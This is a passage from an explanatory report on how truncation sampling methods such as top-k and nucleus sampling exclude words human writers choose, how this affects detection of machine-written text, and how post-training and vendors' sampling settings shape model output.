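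The term in the sum is 1 if the writer's token lies outside the kept set and 0 if it lies inside.

The table shows this for an invented sentence, "The plumber mended the boiler with a spoon", using made-up numbers and treating each word as one token. Nucleus sampling keeps a word if the total probability of all likelier words is less than $p$, so the table lists that total.

| Word | Rank | Probability of all likelier words | Top-k, $k=10$ | Nucleus, $p=0.9$ |
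|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | kept | kept |
| plumber | 2,400 | 0.97 | excluded | excluded |
| mended | 60 | 0.88 | excluded | kept |
| the | 1 | 0 | kept | kept |
| boiler | 14 | 0.55 | excluded | kept |
| with | 7 | 0.92 | kept | excluded |
| a | 2 | 0.35 | kept | kept |
| spoon | 300 | 0.96 | excluded | excluded |

Top-k sampling excludes four of the eight words (50%), and nucleus sampling excludes three (37.5%). The two rules give different results for "boiler" because a plumber can mend many things, so 13 likelier words hold only 55% of the probability. They give different results for "with" because the model assigns almost all the probability to the sentence ending or continuing in one of six other ways.

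### Rates in real writing

Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models (GPT-2 XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B) over 5,261 human texts from fiction, the news site Wikinews and Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of human tokens that truncation excluded, averaged over the five models.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 49.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
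| $k=10$ | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| $k=50$ | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| $p=0.6$ | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 28.7 |
| $p=0.9$ | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| $p=0.95$ | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| $p=0.99$ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A 200-token passage written by a person would contain, on average, about 36 tokens that top-k sampling with k = 10 could not produce and about 8 that nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 could not. About three quarters of the human-written tokens were among the model's five most probable predictions, and half were the most probable one, but 4% to 7% ranked below 100th.

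Top-k sampling at 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 exclude almost the same share of human-chosen words overall, but the shares differ by genre. Of the three genres, news has the lowest exclusion rate under top-k sampling and the highest under nucleus sampling. News is the most predictable genre, so its words more often rank in the top 50. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident, so this predictability no longer lowers the exclusion rate for news.

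The share of human tokens that truncation excludes closely matches the share of probability it removes. In a second analysis with the same models, top-k sampling at 10 removed 18% of the probability and excluded 18.8% of human tokens, while nucleus sampling at 0.9 removed 8% and excluded 8.8%. A model with accurate probabilities would show this match, so the rates are not evidence that people favour unlikely words more than the models predict. Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest that writers choose the excluded words because they have something specific to communicate, but acknowledge that this is an interpretation.

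The models had probably seen much of the fiction and Wikipedia text in training, which would make it easier to predict and lower the measured exclusion rates. To check this, the researchers tested a Wikinews report on events of January 2026, after the models' training data ended. At $k=10$, 24.6% of the report's tokens fell outside GPT-2 XL's candidate set and 14.8% outside Qwen2-7B's, compared with a five-model average of 15.7% for news. One passage is too little to show whether training exposure lowered the rates.

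### Content words

Truncation excludes content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers) far more often than function words such as "the", "of" and "she". The researchers measured this on 600 human passages with the three smaller GPT-2 models, using software to label each token's part of speech. At $k=10$, 42.4% of content-word tokens fell outside the kept set, compared with 12.0% of function-word tokens, a ratio of about 3.5.

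Raising $k$ to 50 lowered the share of human-chosen words that top-k sampling rules out to 24.4% for content words and 2.7% for function words. This ninefold difference fits the excess of pronouns that Clark and colleagues found in GPT-2's top-k text.

At $k=10$, more than 50% of the adverbs, verbs and adjectives that human writers chose fell outside the top $k$, compared with about 35% of nouns and names. This may be partly because a text often repeats its nouns and names, and a word is easier to predict once it has appeared. The analysis also counts each piece of a split word separately, and the last pieces of a long name are usually easy to predict.

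Larger GPT-2 models excluded fewer content words. On news, the rate fell from 40.5% for the smallest of the three models to 32.5% for the largest. But every model, in every genre, still excluded content words 3.3 to 3.8 times as often as function words.

### Detection from two measurements

Garcés Arias and colleagues then tested how well predictability and phrase diversity separate human from machine text. Predictability is the average log probability of a text's tokens under OPT-2.7B, and phrase diversity is the measure of repeated runs of two to four tokens described earlier. They generated 1,862,394 texts under 59 sampling settings with six open models (the earlier five families plus DeepSeek). For every combination of model, genre and setting, they trained three simple classifiers on the two measurements. The average AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.974, depending on the type of classifier.

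That average gives heavy weight to contrastive search, which accounts for 35 of the 59 settings. This method takes the $k$ most probable tokens and picks one by a score that also penalises similarity to the earlier text. Top-k sampling accounts for seven settings and nucleus sampling for five, with average AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.956. Beam search was the easiest to detect, at 0.997. OPT-2.7B also had the prompt when it scored each text, an advantage that detectors usually lack in ordinary use.

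For nucleus sampling, AUROC fell from 0.978 at $p=0.6$ to 0.935 at $p=0.95$, as the exclusion rates would predict. For top-k sampling, it fell from 0.988 at $k=1$ to 0.924 at $k=15$, then rose to 0.955 at $k=50$. Text sampled at $k=50$ was easier to detect than text sampled at $k=10$ (0.955 against 0.929), even though $k=50$ excludes less than half as many human tokens, so exclusion alone does not predict the result. The library defaults mentioned earlier also make such differences hard to interpret.

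Neither measurement is a direct count of missing words. Truncation raises average predictability, but so does anything else that makes text bland. Phrase diversity captures repetition, which is clearly a large part of the signal at the strictest settings. Human texts scored 94.1 for diversity, while human and machine texts together averaged 57.8 at $k=1$ and 87.2 at $k=15$. The machine texts at $k=1$ must therefore have scored below 57.8. Garcés Arias and colleagues say that further analysis must separate how much of the signal comes from repetition, from missing words and from the way a sampler picks among the words it keeps.

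The signal carried over well between models. A classifier trained only on GPT-2 XL's output reached an average AUROC of 0.949 on the five newer models, against 0.950 for classifiers trained on each model's own output. The lowest score was 0.908 on Falcon 2, where a classifier trained on Falcon 2's own output did no better. But the five newer models are all small open ones from 2023 and 2024. Over three quarters of the test settings used contrastive search or beam search, so the result is weaker evidence about nucleus or top-k text.

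In the abstract of an early version, dated March 2026, Garcés Arias and colleagues wrote that truncation settings accounted for most of the variation in detectability, and that neither model size nor architecture correlated strongly with it. The latest version drops the first claim and reports statistically significant effects of both size and architecture. Llama 3.1 was the easiest model to detect (0.993) and Falcon 2 the hardest (0.945), though inherited default settings may explain part of that difference.

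### Samplers with a probability floor

If excluding words that human writers choose makes text detectable, a sampler that excludes fewer of them should produce text that is harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with two samplers from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, the 2022 study that criticised how nucleus sampling continues "My name".

Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed floor, $\epsilon$, while the floor in eta sampling depends on how spread out the prediction is. In the peaked context from the start of this report, an epsilon floor of 0.0009 keeps all four leading words, where nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps two, and still removes the 2,000 words in the tail. In the flat context, the same floor keeps all thirty words, where nucleus sampling keeps 25.

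| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 92% |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 96% |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 | 94% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 96% |
| Eta, 0.002 | 6.8% | 66 | 94% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 95% |
| Typical, 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 | 92% |

Garcés Arias and colleagues emphasise that epsilon sampling, which removes tokens below a probability floor, excludes as few as 4.2% of human-chosen words, compared with 8.8% for nucleus sampling at 0.9. Much of that drop comes from keeping 96% of the probability instead of 92%. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 also keeps 96% and excludes only slightly more human-chosen words than epsilon sampling, but it needs more than twice as many tokens. Typical sampling gave no improvement on nucleus sampling.

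The researchers then generated text from all 5,261 prompts with GPT-2 XL and Qwen2-7B and trained the same kinds of classifier on it. For Qwen2-7B, as predicted, AUROC was lower for settings that excluded fewer human tokens. With the most permissive floor, it was 0.14 to 0.16 lower than with nucleus sampling at 0.9.

The results for GPT-2 XL showed no such clear pattern. Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 lowered the exclusion rate for human tokens from 9.2% to 6.1%, but AUROC rose by 0.011 with one type of classifier and fell by 0.105 with another. Eta sampling at 0.002 excluded slightly fewer human tokens than nucleus sampling, and its text was easier to detect with both types of classifier.

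Even the Qwen2-7B result doesn't show that the missing words are the cause, because a more permissive sampling rule also makes the whole text less predictable, and one of the two measurements detects that change. Typical sampling stayed within 0.006 of nucleus sampling for both models, which is consistent with the two methods' equal exclusion rates.

### Detectability and quality

Text that is hard to detect can still be bad. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared their classifier's scores with 300 human ratings of quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and found no statistically significant correlation (0.097). Beam search was the most detectable method and had the lowest average rating, 2.00. Contrastive search averaged only slightly higher, at 2.30, although its settings included the least detectable one in the test, with an AUROC of 0.53. Human writing averaged 3.26.

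Llama 3.1 with beam search continued a military biography by listing the same officer as commander of the 1st Battalion, then the 2nd, then the 3rd, and so on. Qwen 2 with a strong contrastive penalty continued the same biography with strings of broken words. The classifier gave the repetitive text a 1.00 probability of being machine-written and the gibberish 0.88. It detects departures from human statistics in both directions, but it can still classify incoherent text as human if the text's averages happen to fall in the human range.

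Machine-generated news was the hardest of the three genres to detect, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.982 for fiction. Human news was also the most predictable, with a perplexity of about 11 under OPT-2.7B compared with 19 for fiction, so it differed less from machine-generated text.

### Commercial chat models and their settings

Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested two commercial chat models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The same two measurements detected the models' text with AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.989. The researchers had to use the companies' default sampling settings, so they could not tell whether the traces came from the sampler or from the training that turned these models into assistants. They call for tests of the same model before and after that training, with identical sampling.

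Such experiments have become harder to run on commercial models because companies have been withdrawing sampling controls. In August 2025, Anthropic asked developers in its *Release Notes* to set temperature or top-p for Claude Opus 4.1, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and says they have no effect. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a library for calling different models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default.

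Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0, and warns that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance. This agrees with the experiments on reasoning models, where higher temperatures removed most loops. Google's migration guide has since deprecated all three settings, according to the software developer Schmalbach, and two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore them.

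A user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception because its default reasoning setting, "none", allows temperature and top-p.

These changes limit what a user can do to the text, but a company can still apply a top-k or top-p limit on its own servers. Dubois and colleagues produced large swings in detection by changing the settings of one small model. Such swings are now mainly a concern for open models, whose users control the sampler.

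### Post-training as a source of traces

Post-training can concentrate a model's probability on so few tokens that truncated sampling removes little. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

Chat models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models, and at the start of a response it could drop from about 12 to 1.2. The branching factor is about 1.2 when, for example, one token has a probability of 0.96 and another has 0.04. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 always picks the first token in that case, but untruncated sampling already picks it 96% of the time.

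Yang and colleagues then tested how sampling settings affect accuracy on science exam questions. When they moved from a temperature of 0.6 and $p=0.9$ to plain untruncated sampling, the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its chat version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B chat model dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%, so sampling settings can matter for chat models too. Exam accuracy is only indirect evidence about word statistics.

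No single stage of post-training explains the narrowing. Yang and colleagues measured story writing by OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example answers lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization) lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same two stages lowered it by 14.9% and 25.6%.

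*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the controlled comparison that Garcés Arias and colleagues asked for. It compares base models with their chat versions, using the same human-written openings from news, essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and keeps only continuations within 20% of the human length. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. In all five genres, the chat models' texts shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of pre-2023 writing than the base models' texts did.

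A gap that large shows that these two detectors respond mainly to something post-training adds. Base-model text may still differ statistically from human writing, because Anand and colleagues had first removed the base models' degenerate outputs, which would have been easier to catch, and commercial detectors are probably trained mostly on chat models' writing.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 by the chat model GPT-4-Turbo on comparable topics. The GPT-4-Turbo essays had lower average surprise than the human ones, and their surprise varied less from token to token. The comparison included no essays from a base model, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from other causes.

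Post-training makes language models use certain words more often. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all the words researchers had identified as overused by language models were more frequent in the output of Llama's chat version than in that of its base version. In the study's experiment, people also preferred texts with those words, so the models may have learned to overuse them from human ratings.

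Training on such ratings can also increase repetition. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025), a Llama-7B model trained this way wrote longer and more repetitive answers, and both detectors in the study detected them more easily. Longer texts are easier to detect, so repetition may not be the only reason.

Post-training doesn't always change text in the same direction, though. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in ten essays from each of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four in about 8,200 words and the chat version used none, while a model from OpenAI used 14 per 1,000 words. Without a count from the OpenAI model's base version, the comparison can't show how much of its em dash use came from post-training.

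How often models use the Mandarin construction studied in *Not X, but When* (2026) also depends on the developer. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for human writers. Of twelve open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, some base and some post-trained, ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The usual stages of open post-training had not led to frequent use, though the commercial models may also differ in size and training data.

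Sampling can change a text's style even when post-training has more influence. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writing on six dimensions of style, and the Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall. GPT-3.5-turbo, used to continue a text instead of answering a request, did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0.
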